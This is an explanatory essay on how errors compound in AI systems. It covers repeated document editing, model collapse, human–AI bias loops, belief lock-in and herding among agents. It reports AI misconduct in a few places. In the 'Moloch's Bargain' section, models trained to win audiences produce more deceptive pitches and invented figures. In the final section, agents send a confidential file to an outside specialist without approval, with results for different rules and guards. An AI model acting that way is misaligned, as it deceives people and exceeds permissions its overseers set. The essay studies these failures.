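To avoid having to write a correct answer for every edit, the team used pairs of edits in which the second undoes the first. In one pair, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into a separate file for each expense category. Then, in a new session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference is damage caused by the edits. Ten pairs in a row make 20 edits, each starting from the result of the one before.

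A program then scored how closely the document still matched the original. Each field had its own scoring rules, written so that harmless changes would not count. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing it to 800 g can lower the score a lot.

After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost an average of 25% of a document's content, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50%. These percentages depend on how the researchers weighted different parts of a document, so a 25% loss doesn't mean exactly a quarter of the words were wrong.

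Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models keeping at least 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured documents than on ordinary prose.

When the team gave four of the models basic tools for reading and writing files and running code, their final scores were about six points lower on average. The models often used the tools to write out whole files again, which gave them the same chance to introduce errors as they had without tools. Microsoft, the team's employer, points out in a follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, that commercial systems can add checks and specialised tools that this simple setup lacked.

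DELEGATE-52 is a stress test, since few offices would repeatedly split and merge the same accounts without anyone checking the result. But it was lenient in other ways. In about one in six of the sampled steps, the model made only part of the requested edit, and a partial edit is probably easier to undo than a complete one. The documents were also only a few pages long. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 kept 91% of the shortest documents after 20 edits but only 60% of documents about ten times as long.

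### Testing the compounding formula

Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.8% of the content after the first pair of edits. If it had lost the same share of what remained with every pair, it would have kept 0.968 to the power of 10, or about 72%, after ten pairs. It actually kept 80.9%. The table shows the same comparison for other models.

| Model | Kept after 2 edits | Forecast for 20 edits | Kept after 20 edits |
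|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |

All 19 models kept more than this formula predicts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the formula is close at first, predicting 82% after 12 edits when the model kept 84%. But the model lost only three more points over the last eight edits.

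Repetition probably explains much of the slowdown. Most documents came with fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the later rounds repeated earlier ones, and a model that has already lost the footnotes while merging files can't lose them again. When the team had GPT-5.4 repeat a single pair of edits ten times, it kept 87%, compared with 67% when the edits varied. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) gives similar examples of text that soon stopped changing much when translated back and forth between English and French, but some texts that a model repeatedly rephrased kept drifting.

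Averaging also makes the losses appear to slow down. Suppose half of the documents never lose anything and the other half lose 6.4% per round. The average loss in the first round is 3.2%, the same as for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but after ten rounds an average of 76% remains, compared with 72% if every document lost 3.2% per round. The actual damage was very uneven, and most of it came from single rounds in which a document lost at least ten points. By the end, this had happened in 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs.

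In the earlier formula (next error = g × present error + b), a loop gain (g) of about 0.88 and a new error (b) of 3.2% per round would give nearly the right final figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The gain is below 1 probably because b fell as the edits became familiar, not because something removed 12% of the error each round. The model never saw the original again, so it had no reliable way to restore what was missing. The new error per round could rise again as soon as someone asked for a new kind of edit. In a longer run, GPT-5.4 kept only 59% after 100 edits and was still losing content.

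### Why short tests can mislead

After two edits, GPT-5 was slightly ahead of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. After 20, it was 16 points behind. In the first round of two edits, 15% of GPT-5's runs and 19% of Kimi's lost ten points or more, but by the end the figures were 72% and 61%. A single round includes few of these large failures and only one kind of edit per run, so it is a poor guide to how a model will handle the next nine rounds. A one-round test would still have identified the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was ahead from start to finish.

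Short tests can also understate the harm done by giving a model unnecessary documents. Models in the study normally received some related documents they didn't need along with the one to edit. Removing these raised GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two edits, but by 6.3 points after 20.

The weakest models damaged documents mostly by deleting content, while the Claude models did so mostly by introducing errors into content that remained. A reader might notice a missing page, but a wrong figure in a complete table is much harder to spot.

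### Texts retold by model after model

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment similar to the children's game in which players whisper a message from one to the next. The researchers gave a model a text written by a person, passed its version to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this 50 times. In each chain, they told the model to rephrase the text, continue it or take inspiration from it.

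They then compared how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were at the start and the end. If two texts start 0.6 apart on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1 and end 0.06 apart, the chain has pulled both towards much the same level, which the team calls an *attractor*. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length, and stronger when the instructions were more open-ended.

A text that has reached an attractor may stop changing, but by then it reflects what is typical of the model rather than what the original said. According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), mathematical models of learning similarly predict that when each learner sees only the previous learner's output, the chain will drift towards what the learners already expect and away from the evidence. Unlike models trained on their own output, the language models in the telephone game learned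 nothing between rounds.

Repeated rewriting by language models can change a document's facts as well as its tone. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One text was a news story about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten round trips through Thai, the story described a bus receiving a $50,000 fine. After 100, it described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation for being hit by a rock. Translation through French did much less damage.

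Tighter instructions reduced the distortion, as did making the model choose its words less randomly. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) describes a rerun of an earlier telephone game with 15 AI agents. The message drifted faster when the researchers removed the instruction to pass it on "as accurately as possible". The drift was not statistically distinguishable from that seen when they told the agents to be as inaccurate as possible.

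A capable model with clear instructions can avoid nearly all of this loss when it only has to pass information on. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) sent 12-fact briefs through six hand-overs. A strong model kept at least 97% of the facts in every format tested, and all of them when told to include every fact and copy names and numbers exactly. A very small model kept 61% to 82%. Zeng argues that heavy losses require either a weak model or a task that changes the content, as the edits in DELEGATE-52 do.

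Zeng also replaced a name with a wrong one halfway through some of the small model's chains. In every format, the wrong name survived the remaining three hand-overs in at least 83% of chains, but errors among the other facts did not detectably increase. This kind of error has a loop gain close to 1, because it usually stays in the message but doesn't grow.

### Newer models

The newest model in DELEGATE-52 dates from March 2026, and models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's models had already gone from 14.7% to 71.5% on the test in 16 months.

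Other benchmarks suggest that the error per edit has fallen further. In *3DCodeEdit* (2026), which tests edits to programs that produce 3D objects, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34% and the later Opus 5.5 scored 68%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 35% and its successor, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54%. These scores measure single edits of one specialised kind, so they don't show how much of a document the newer models would preserve after 20 edits.

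Losses still build up over several rounds. In *AVCodeEdit* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol and two other recent models made three successive edits to code for audio and video. Some checks covered material that was supposed to stay the same. Of the checks that the models passed at first, 8–12% failed by the third round. *WordEval* (2026) found that even the strongest of eight AI systems scored lower when it had to combine several edits in one Word document.

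A lower error rate allows more edits before the damage becomes serious. If a model lost 1.6% per round of two edits, half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss in the first round, the simple formula predicts that it would keep 85% after 20 edits instead of 72%, but only 45% after 100.

### Case files, laws and medical records

None of these experiments followed records in a working institution, so any conclusion about courts, parliaments or hospitals is an inference. The damage could be greater there because case files and medical notes can stay in use for years and contain a lot of ordinary prose, which models preserved less well than code. But institutions usually add to a record more often than they rewrite it, and they can keep old versions, which could limit the damage.

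Even rare failures would matter at the scale of a government. Suppose a model seriously damages a record in one edit out of a thousand, and an agency has a million records that each go through 50 edits. If the failures are independent, about 49,000 records, or 5%, would end up damaged, although most of the agency's staff would rarely see the model make a mistake.

In law, a small change in wording can matter more than a missing page. Australia's welfare penalty system became unlawful partly because "must" had become "may", a change that would barely affect an overall similarity score. Laws also rely on definitions in other laws. *LEDGER* (2026), which describes a system for editing linked documents, warns that errors could spread between them unnoticed.

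A medical record can be corrected in a way that DELEGATE-52 didn't allow, because a doctor can ask a returning patient about an old diagnosis and find out that it was wrong. If the doctor reads only an AI summary of earlier AI summaries, a wrong diagnosis could persist as Zeng's wrong name did.

The most direct safeguard is to keep the original and compare each new version with both the original and the previous version. If each version is compared only with the previous one, every step can look acceptable while the total change grows. *RevGuard* (2026) proposes using software to set in advance which parts of a document an edit may change and which version it applies to. This would prevent a model from overwriting a colleague's work with an old copy of the file, but it would not catch a wrong dose or date in the passage the model was supposed to change. Someone would still have to check that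 passage against the source.

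## Beliefs and language shared between people and models

People learn from what they read, and AI companies train new models partly on what people write. An error can therefore pass from people to a model, from the model to its users, and from those users into the training data for the next model. By contrast, language models that keep rewriting a document learn nothing between rounds.

### How a slight bias grew

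In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced a small error through most of this loop. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image-recognition program on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

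The program enlarged the bias because people's answers were inconsistent as well as biased. They were right only 63% of the time, so a face was a poor predictor of a person's answer. When the answer is hard to predict, a program makes the fewest errors by choosing the more common one. To test this explanation, the team trained the program on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and it chose "more sad" every time. When they trained it on accurate answers with the same three-point bias, its bias stayed at three points.

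Another 50 people then judged 300 sets, seeing the program's answer to each one after giving their own. Before they saw any of its answers, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Once they began seeing them, they averaged 56.3%, an increase of 0.84 standard deviations, and reached 61% by the last of six blocks. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the program's answer to the same set, so they had absorbed its bias and were not just copying it.

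The bias did not spread in the same way between people. When human partners replaced the program, the share of "more sad" answers rose from 50.6% to 51.5%, which could easily be chance. People changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the program but in only 11% of disagreements with a human partner. Part of the difference came from telling people that their partner was a program. When the researchers passed the program off as a person, people still became more biased, but only about half as much by the end.

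A three-point bias therefore grew to six points on average and 11 by the end. If every round amplified the bias this much, the loop gain would be at least 2 until the bias approached its ceiling of 50 points. But Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once, without training a second program on the new answers. Nobody told the participants which answers were correct, and they saw the program's opinion after every judgement, which is more exposure than most people get in daily life. The experiment also doesn't show how long the learned bias lasts.

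In another of their experiments, 120 participants estimated what share of moving dots were going right. A program that overestimated the share by 25 percentage points on average raised participants' own estimates by only two points. An accurate program cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The two programs influenced people equally, but people believed the accurate one had influenced them more, which makes them less likely to correct for the biased one's influence.

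The team also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for photos of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. After seeing these images, people picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, describe similar results in hiring. People who worked with a moderately biased model copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. The commentary also claims that such decisions flow back into training data, so that bias compounds from one generation of models to the next. It cites studies in which many biases were stronger in newer models. This fits the claim, but there might be other reasons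 for the increase, such as newer models learning more thoroughly from the same older text. Nobody has yet traced a bias from a model into people's decisions and then into the next model.

### Model collapse

The last step of the loop is easier to study without people. *Model collapse* is the damage that can occur when models train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that such models gradually lose information about the original data, starting with whatever was rare.

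Suppose adult heights follow a bell curve with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A simple model fits a bell curve to 100 real heights and generates 100 new ones. The next model fits its own curve to only those 100 generated heights and generates another 100, and so on.

Any 100 heights lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one. The usual way of fitting the curve therefore captures, on average, only 99% of the variance (the square of the standard deviation). After 100 generations, about 37% of the original variance is left (0.99 to the power of 100), which gives a standard deviation of about 6 cm. One person in 740 is taller than two metres in the original population, compared with roughly one in three million on the narrower curve, if the average is still 170 cm.

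The average also drifts away from 170 cm. Each model's average is a little too high or too low, and the next model cannot detect the error. After 100 generations, the average is typically about 8 cm from the truth. The loss of variety is systematic, because each generation tends to have a narrower curve than the last, while the drift comes from random errors that accumulate because nothing corrects them.

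Shumailov and colleagues prove a version of this using a formula that corrects the 1% shortfall. The average variance over many runs stays the same, but only because the curve widens a lot in a few of them. A typical run still keeps only about 36% of its variance after 100 generations, and the variance in every run eventually shrinks to nothing. They also prove that the expected distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this growth comes entirely from the curve's average drifting, though readers could easily attribute it to lost variety.

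Words can disappear for good. A word that makes up 2% of a text has a 13% chance of being absent from a random 100-word sample. If the next model learns only from that sample, neither that model nor any later one can produce the word again.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model on Wikipedia articles, training each generation on text from the one before. Later models' writing was less varied, with more of the text that the first model would have rated as likely. They also wrote some sentences that the first model would never have produced, which the team attributes to accumulated errors. Even the first model was weak, and when asked to continue a passage about church towers, it described an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century". According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the models' error in predicting real text rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5%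 to 50% above the first model's. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

### Keeping the original data

In the heights example, each model discards all but the latest 100 heights. AI companies have no reason to do this, since they can keep their existing data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) showed that when synthetic data (data generated by a model) accumulate alongside the original data, the error of a simple statistical model has an upper limit, however many generations follow.

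Suppose each model adds its 100 heights to a shared pool, and the next one learns from the whole pool. After 100 generations, on average about 98% of the variance is left instead of 37%, and the mean height is typically off by 1.3 cm instead of 8 cm, even though only 1% of the pool is real by then. The errors stay smaller because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the pool. The tenth batch moves the result only about a tenth as far as the first.

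*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse for a broader class of models, even as the share of real data approaches zero, if each generation has enough samples. But keeping the old data does not guarantee this, because the paper also constructs artificial cases where the usual assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

Researchers still disagreed in 2026 about how serious the problem is. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that making just 0.1% of the training data synthetic can stop a model from improving. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is nearly impossible. But Schaeffer and colleagues consider catastrophic collapse unlikely, because the experiments that produce it mostly discard the real data.

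Some of this disagreement is about words. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and another disagreed because it had levelled off. The 0.1% result and the upper limit on error can also both be true, because the first is about whether extra data keep making a model better and the second is about whether repeated training keeps making it worse.

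Sample size also matters a great deal. With a million heights per generation instead of 100, the models would lose only about 0.01% of the variance in 100 generations, even if all the old data were discarded. Real training sets are far larger, but their sample for a rare language or an unusual medical condition may be only a few hundred documents. Schaeffer and colleagues expect models to lose some of this rare material, though they can't say how much or how soon.

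OpenAI's models improved greatly at editing documents between 2024 and 2026, while AI text was spreading across the web. This is evidence against a general collapse, but only weak evidence about how models handle rare material, because an average score can hide a decline there.

Keeping some real data may also protect the variety of a model's output better than its accuracy. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), adding more synthetic data to a fixed amount of real data left the spread of a model's output roughly constant but moved the output as a whole further from where it had started. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that fluency and factual accuracy diverge in language models trained on their predecessors' text. The warning signs that Xie and Hu recommend watching include heavier use of the most common words and fewer distinct phrases, neither of which would appear if a model stated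 the same falsehood in many different ways.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who trust an AI that has learned from them may not notice when a belief they share with it is wrong, even though they go on observing the world while they use the AI.

In one mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps taking measurements, which are noisy but right on average. An AI adviser combines everyone's current beliefs and reports the result, and people then adjust their beliefs towards it. They treat the adviser as an independent source, although its answer already contains their earlier opinions. They therefore count the same evidence twice, become too confident and pass that confidence back to the adviser.

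The outcome depends on how much the two sides trust each other. A trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as just as reliable as one's own, and 0 means ignoring it. The critical quantity is

number of people × the AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI

If the product of the number of people, their trust in the model and the model's trust in them is above 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new measurements can, and the group never reaches the truth. With 100 people, the product reaches 1 when trust is only 0.1 in each direction. In simulations, groups at 0.9 found the right answer, while every group at 1.1 settled on a wrong one. The product plays much the same role as the loop gain and has the same threshold.

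The theorem shows that the final belief will be wrong, but not by how much. In this model, people's measurement errors are independent and partly cancel, so a large group could become certain of an answer that is only slightly off. The error would be larger if people shared a bias from the start. Qiu and colleagues point out that people may trust each opinion less when it comes from a larger group, which would limit the product, and that fact-checking pulls beliefs back towards the truth.

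They then simulated the process with language models. A hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, started with different opinions taken from an online debating forum, on questions such as whether a falling population is good for young people. Another copy played the trusted expert, whose views came from the group. Opinions were initially spread across a scale from 0 to 1, but after 200 rounds they had gathered near 0.1 or 0.9. They had become less varied but not necessarily less accurate, since most of the questions have no agreed answer. The group and the expert were copies of the same model, and the group was told to trust the expert, so opinions may have converged more easily than they would among people.

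Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through a free website over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on ideas related to morality, politics or religion. If models learn from people and then influence them, that variety should begin to fall faster when a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one.

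On the team's main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three such switches in the data. Other measures mostly showed the same pattern for two of the switches but gave mixed results for the last version of GPT-3.5. A separate analysis of the most active 1% of users found declines on all six measures, though only two were statistically significant. The longer trend was less clear, since moral and political ideas became less varied among GPT-4 users but more varied among GPT-3.5 users.

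A feedback loop is only one possible explanation for a change in trend on a particular date. A new version may be better at certain tasks and so attract different requests. Other events can coincide with the switch, and coincidence is hard to rule out with only three dates. OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations, so the argument depends on its other users being similar. Messages are also an imperfect guide to beliefs, since someone can ask a chatbot about fewer political subjects without changing their mind about any of them. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. They suggest randomized experiments, which AI companies could run on their own chatbots.

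Dohnány and colleagues propose that a similar loop can form in one person's long conversations with a chatbot. They suggest that the chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases reinforce each other, which strengthens harmful beliefs and isolates the user further. Because the loop includes only one person, it has no evidence from other people to counter the error.

### Chatbot phrases in speech and writing

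Words are easier to track than beliefs. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that phrases from chatbots and predictive text, such as "sounds good" and "let me check and get back to you", increasingly appear in daily conversation. People used both phrases long before chatbots, so this is weak evidence that chatbots changed how anyone speaks. A better test would take words that models favour much more than people did and check whether they became more common in unscripted speech after ChatGPT's release.

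Writing is harder to interpret than speech. If a word that chatbots use unusually often spreads through scientific papers, researchers may have picked it up, or a chatbot may have written the sentence. The difference hardly matters for the next model's training data, since the word is in the paper either way. Qiu and colleagues suggest that science could form a closed loop if researchers write papers with language models and reviewers use language models to judge them. Papers might then become more alike in style and perhaps in the questions they address. That would reduce variety, but a paper that uses a chatbot's typical wording can still be correct.

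### Errors that people and models already shared

People and models can make the same mistakes without the models having misled the people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether models were the cause, using questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. The site's archive shows what people predicted before ChatGPT existed.

Spiro had older versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini answer 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters and concludes that asking all three models is barely better than asking one.

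This figure probably overstates how much bias the models share. If two forecasters both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will match on every toss, although neither is biased. In the same way, events nobody could have foreseen make all the models wrong together. But the models did share a bias, since they all overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

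Before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, people on Metaculus made errors much like those the models later made. Across five subject areas, the correlation between the two patterns of error was 0.87. On technology questions, for example, both people and models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 25 points. People could not have learned these errors from ChatGPT, so the models may have learned them from the same written record that had shaped people's views. After the launch, the resemblance disappeared instead of growing, but with only five subject areas and 60 questions from the later period, that change could easily be due to chance.

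Spiro also looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch. People's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but not significantly more than expected if people were simply getting closer to the truth. The test would probably have missed a small influence, since it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models' answers. People with less experience might behave differently.

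Models could still do harm by repeating errors that people already make. As Spiro argues, a colleague might challenge someone's mistaken forecast, whereas a model that learned the same mistake will confirm it. Such a model raises the loop gain by weakening correction, even though it adds no new error. The harm would be hard to detect by comparing people's beliefs before and after they started using AI, because the beliefs would stay the same when they should have improved.

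### When user feedback drives models apart

In Qiu and colleagues' model, everyone consults a single adviser. In reality, people choose between several AI systems, and companies can train each one on ratings from its own users. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) argue in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* that this could make models less alike.

Törnberg and colleagues draw on an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when participants were paid for accurate answers. To see what such sorting might do to the models, they took three small or medium-sized open models and trained two copies of each on simulated feedback, one from users who were 90% Democrats and the other from users who were 90% Republicans.

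The two copies then gave different answers to 12% to 41% of new survey questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the model. In every run, the differences on average matched the politics of the feedback. For one model, the differences also extended consistently to subjects the feedback had not covered.

These figures don't estimate what is happening to commercial chatbots. Real audiences are much less divided than 90 to 10, and with gentler training the copies of the two models tested differed on only 3% to 4% of questions. The team also hasn't shown that people would notice the differences and switch models because of them, which the loop needs to sustain itself. In a simulation with 5,000 users and four models, small initial differences grew only if users cared enough about a model's politics and the models responded strongly enough to their own users' feedback.

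Companies could prevent much of this by pooling feedback. In a test with a smaller model, the two copies disagreed on 32% of questions when each learned only from its own audience, and on 4% when both learned from the whole population. But full pooling recreates the situation in Qiu and colleagues' model, where everyone consults an adviser that has learned from everyone. Separate models would preserve disagreement between groups, and one group might notice another's mistakes. Within each group, though, people could still become confident in a shared error. Qiu and colleagues expect the same problem with AI tailored to individuals, which they think would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

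## Groups of AI agents that compete and copy

Companies increasingly use AI *agents*, programs built on language models that can send messages, run code or place orders. When several agents work in the same market or office, each responds to what the others do. Competition can push them towards dishonesty, and copying can give an early accident lasting effects. Researchers have tested both in simulations, along with rules meant to prevent misbehaviour in groups of agents.

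### Competing for an audience

A seller who loses customers to a rival's exaggerated pitch has a reason to exaggerate too. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a language model to win over an audience makes it less honest, even if nobody asks it to lie. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the god Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

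The researchers used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. A model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini simulated these people using short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The researchers then trained the model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

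Each trained model then competed against its untrained self on new material. El and Zou's headline results are:

- 6.3% more sales, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing
- 4.9% more votes, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric
- 7.5% more engagement, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so "6.3% more sales" means the trained model won 56.3% of the choices. The increases in bad behaviour are relative to starting rates that were mostly low. The sales and election results also combine figures from different training runs. The table instead compares gains and harms from the same run, using the variant with comments.

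| Setting | Model | Choices won | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading pitch | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misleading pitch | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figure | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Invented figure | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figure | 1.7% | 4.8% |
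| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figure | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The test covered 1,024 products, so the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing in Llama's sales pitches is an increase from about 23 misleading pitches to 27, which could easily be chance. Disinformation rose 188.6%, from about 17 posts to 49, which is much harder to explain by chance. But Llama's posts contained fewer invented figures after the same training, so the effect depends on the model.

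"Disinformation" here means any number that was not in the source, so it can include milder errors than the word suggests. In one example, a post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78.

The simulated shoppers saw only the pitches, so an invented detail could win a sale with no risk of losing one. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A real buyer could return the case or leave a bad review, and El and Zou acknowledge that feedback from real people might reduce the problem. The results changed when El and Zou described the simulated people only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading pitches and populist language still increased on average, but invented figures in campaign statements did not.

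The simulated audience predicted people's taste in sales pitches. In a survey, 38 people compared Llama's pitches from before and after training, and preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices (56%). They spent no money and never learned whether the claims were true. If AI assistants take over people's shopping, an audience of language models will be a more realistic test, though a good assistant would look up the product.

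The experiment included only one round of training, and the opponent never adapted. It shows that one round of competing for customers can make some models less honest, but not whether rivals would keep pushing each other further toward dishonesty, which would make the errors compound.

### How an early accident can last

Agents that copy each other can drift without any pressure to cheat. The simplest model of this is the *Pólya urn*, which starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats.

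If the first ball is red, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the next draw has a two in three chance of being red. One time in four, the first three draws are all red, which leaves four red balls and one black. Red then has a 94% chance of being the majority in the long run, although the colours started equal.

Each draw changes the share less than the one before. Adding a red ball to an urn with four red balls out of five raises red's share from 80% to 83%, but adding one to an urn with 400 out of 500 raises it only to 80.04%. The share settles, but at a different level each time the process is run. According to the textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025), every long-run share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. Someone who saw only one urn, with 90% red balls, might well look for a reason red was better.

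This urn has a loop gain of 1, as defined earlier. Red's expected share after the next draw equals its current share, so an early lead neither grows nor shrinks on average.

*Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) explains how a different drawing rule changes the outcome. If the chance of drawing a colour depends on the square of its number of balls, then with two red balls and one black, the chance of red is 80% instead of 67%, and eventually every draw gives the same colour. If it depends on the square root, the chance of red is 59%, and the colours' shares eventually become equal. An early chance lead can therefore grow, persist or fade, depending on how strongly each choice follows the earlier ones.

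### AI agents choosing songs

The MusicLab experiment, described earlier, showed that people also follow popularity. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) adapted the experiment for 168,480 AI agents running on 13 models. They generated 48 new songs so that no model could already know which were popular. Each agent saw the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend.

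For each model, one group of 1,440 agents chose without seeing other agents' recommendations. Eight groups of 720 saw how many recommendations each song already had (weak influence). Another eight groups also saw the most recommended songs at the top of the list (strong influence). Every group started with zero recommendations, so differences between groups with the same model and conditions came from chance and copying, not from the songs.

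The researchers measured how far each group's recommendations diverged from those of the agents who chose independently. Under weak influence, this divergence was on average about nine times as large as in the human experiment, and under strong influence it was four times as large.

Divergence rises faster than the change in recommendations, so nine times the divergence does not mean that nine times as many recommendations changed. Suppose two songs would each get half of the recommendations if everyone chose independently. A 60–40 split then has a divergence of 0.02 and an 80–20 split has a divergence of 0.19, which is more than nine times as large, although the shift from an even split is only three times as large.

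Early choices often decided which songs became popular. With Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model, the first 30 agents' choices under strong influence predicted later popularity almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.998), while popularity among independent agents predicted it poorly (0.12). In the human experiment under weak influence, independent popularity predicted later popularity better (0.74) than the first 30 people's choices did (0.32).

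People also corrected themselves more reliably. In 15 of the 16 human groups, choices were closer to independent taste in the second half of the experiment than in the first. Some AI groups moved closer to independent taste and others moved further away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero.

More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged from independent judgment about as much as people did, while Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much. The link with capability was weaker when agents saw only the counts. Hashemi and colleagues expect herding on simple tasks like this one to decline as models improve, but warn that it could increase on harder tasks or if agents can persuade and pressure each other. Less herding also did not guarantee self-correction.

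The comparison with humans is only rough. People in the original experiment listened to different songs and chose which to download, while the agents read lyrics and had to pick exactly four songs. Agents herded less when they could pick 12. Every group also consisted of copies of one model, and a mixture of models might disagree more.

Copies of one model can also make the same mistake without seeing each other's choices. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a traffic experiment in which agents that received the same warning tended to react the same way, which slowed their journeys. Of the 240 human participants, 129 averaged less than an hour per journey, but no agent did.

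### Written rules and software guards

Rules can change how a group of agents behaves even when the agents stay the same. In *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026), four AI buyers and four AI sellers traded under five sets of rules, with the same goods and payoffs each time. They achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when they submitted sealed bids and software matched them centrally, compared with 56.4% when they bargained in random pairs.

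*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested rules against misconduct. An agent had to delegate work on a company's confidential file to a specialist, either inside the company or at another one. It was allowed to use the outside specialist only with approval or after authorized removal of sensitive material. The outside specialist stayed worth 10 points, or 9 if the agent asked for approval first. The value of keeping the work inside fell in stages from 10 points to 2, which increasingly pressured the agent to send the file out.

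With no rules, violations rose from 0% at the lowest pressure to 20.8% at the highest. These agents had no instruction against outside delegation, so the figures measure how they followed incentives rather than how readily they broke a rule they knew. The table combines the results from all pressure levels.

| Rules | Violations in 384 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 46 |
| Short written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
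| Detailed written rule, plus the file's original permission | 7 |
| Software guard that checks the file's current permission | 22 |
| Software guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 |

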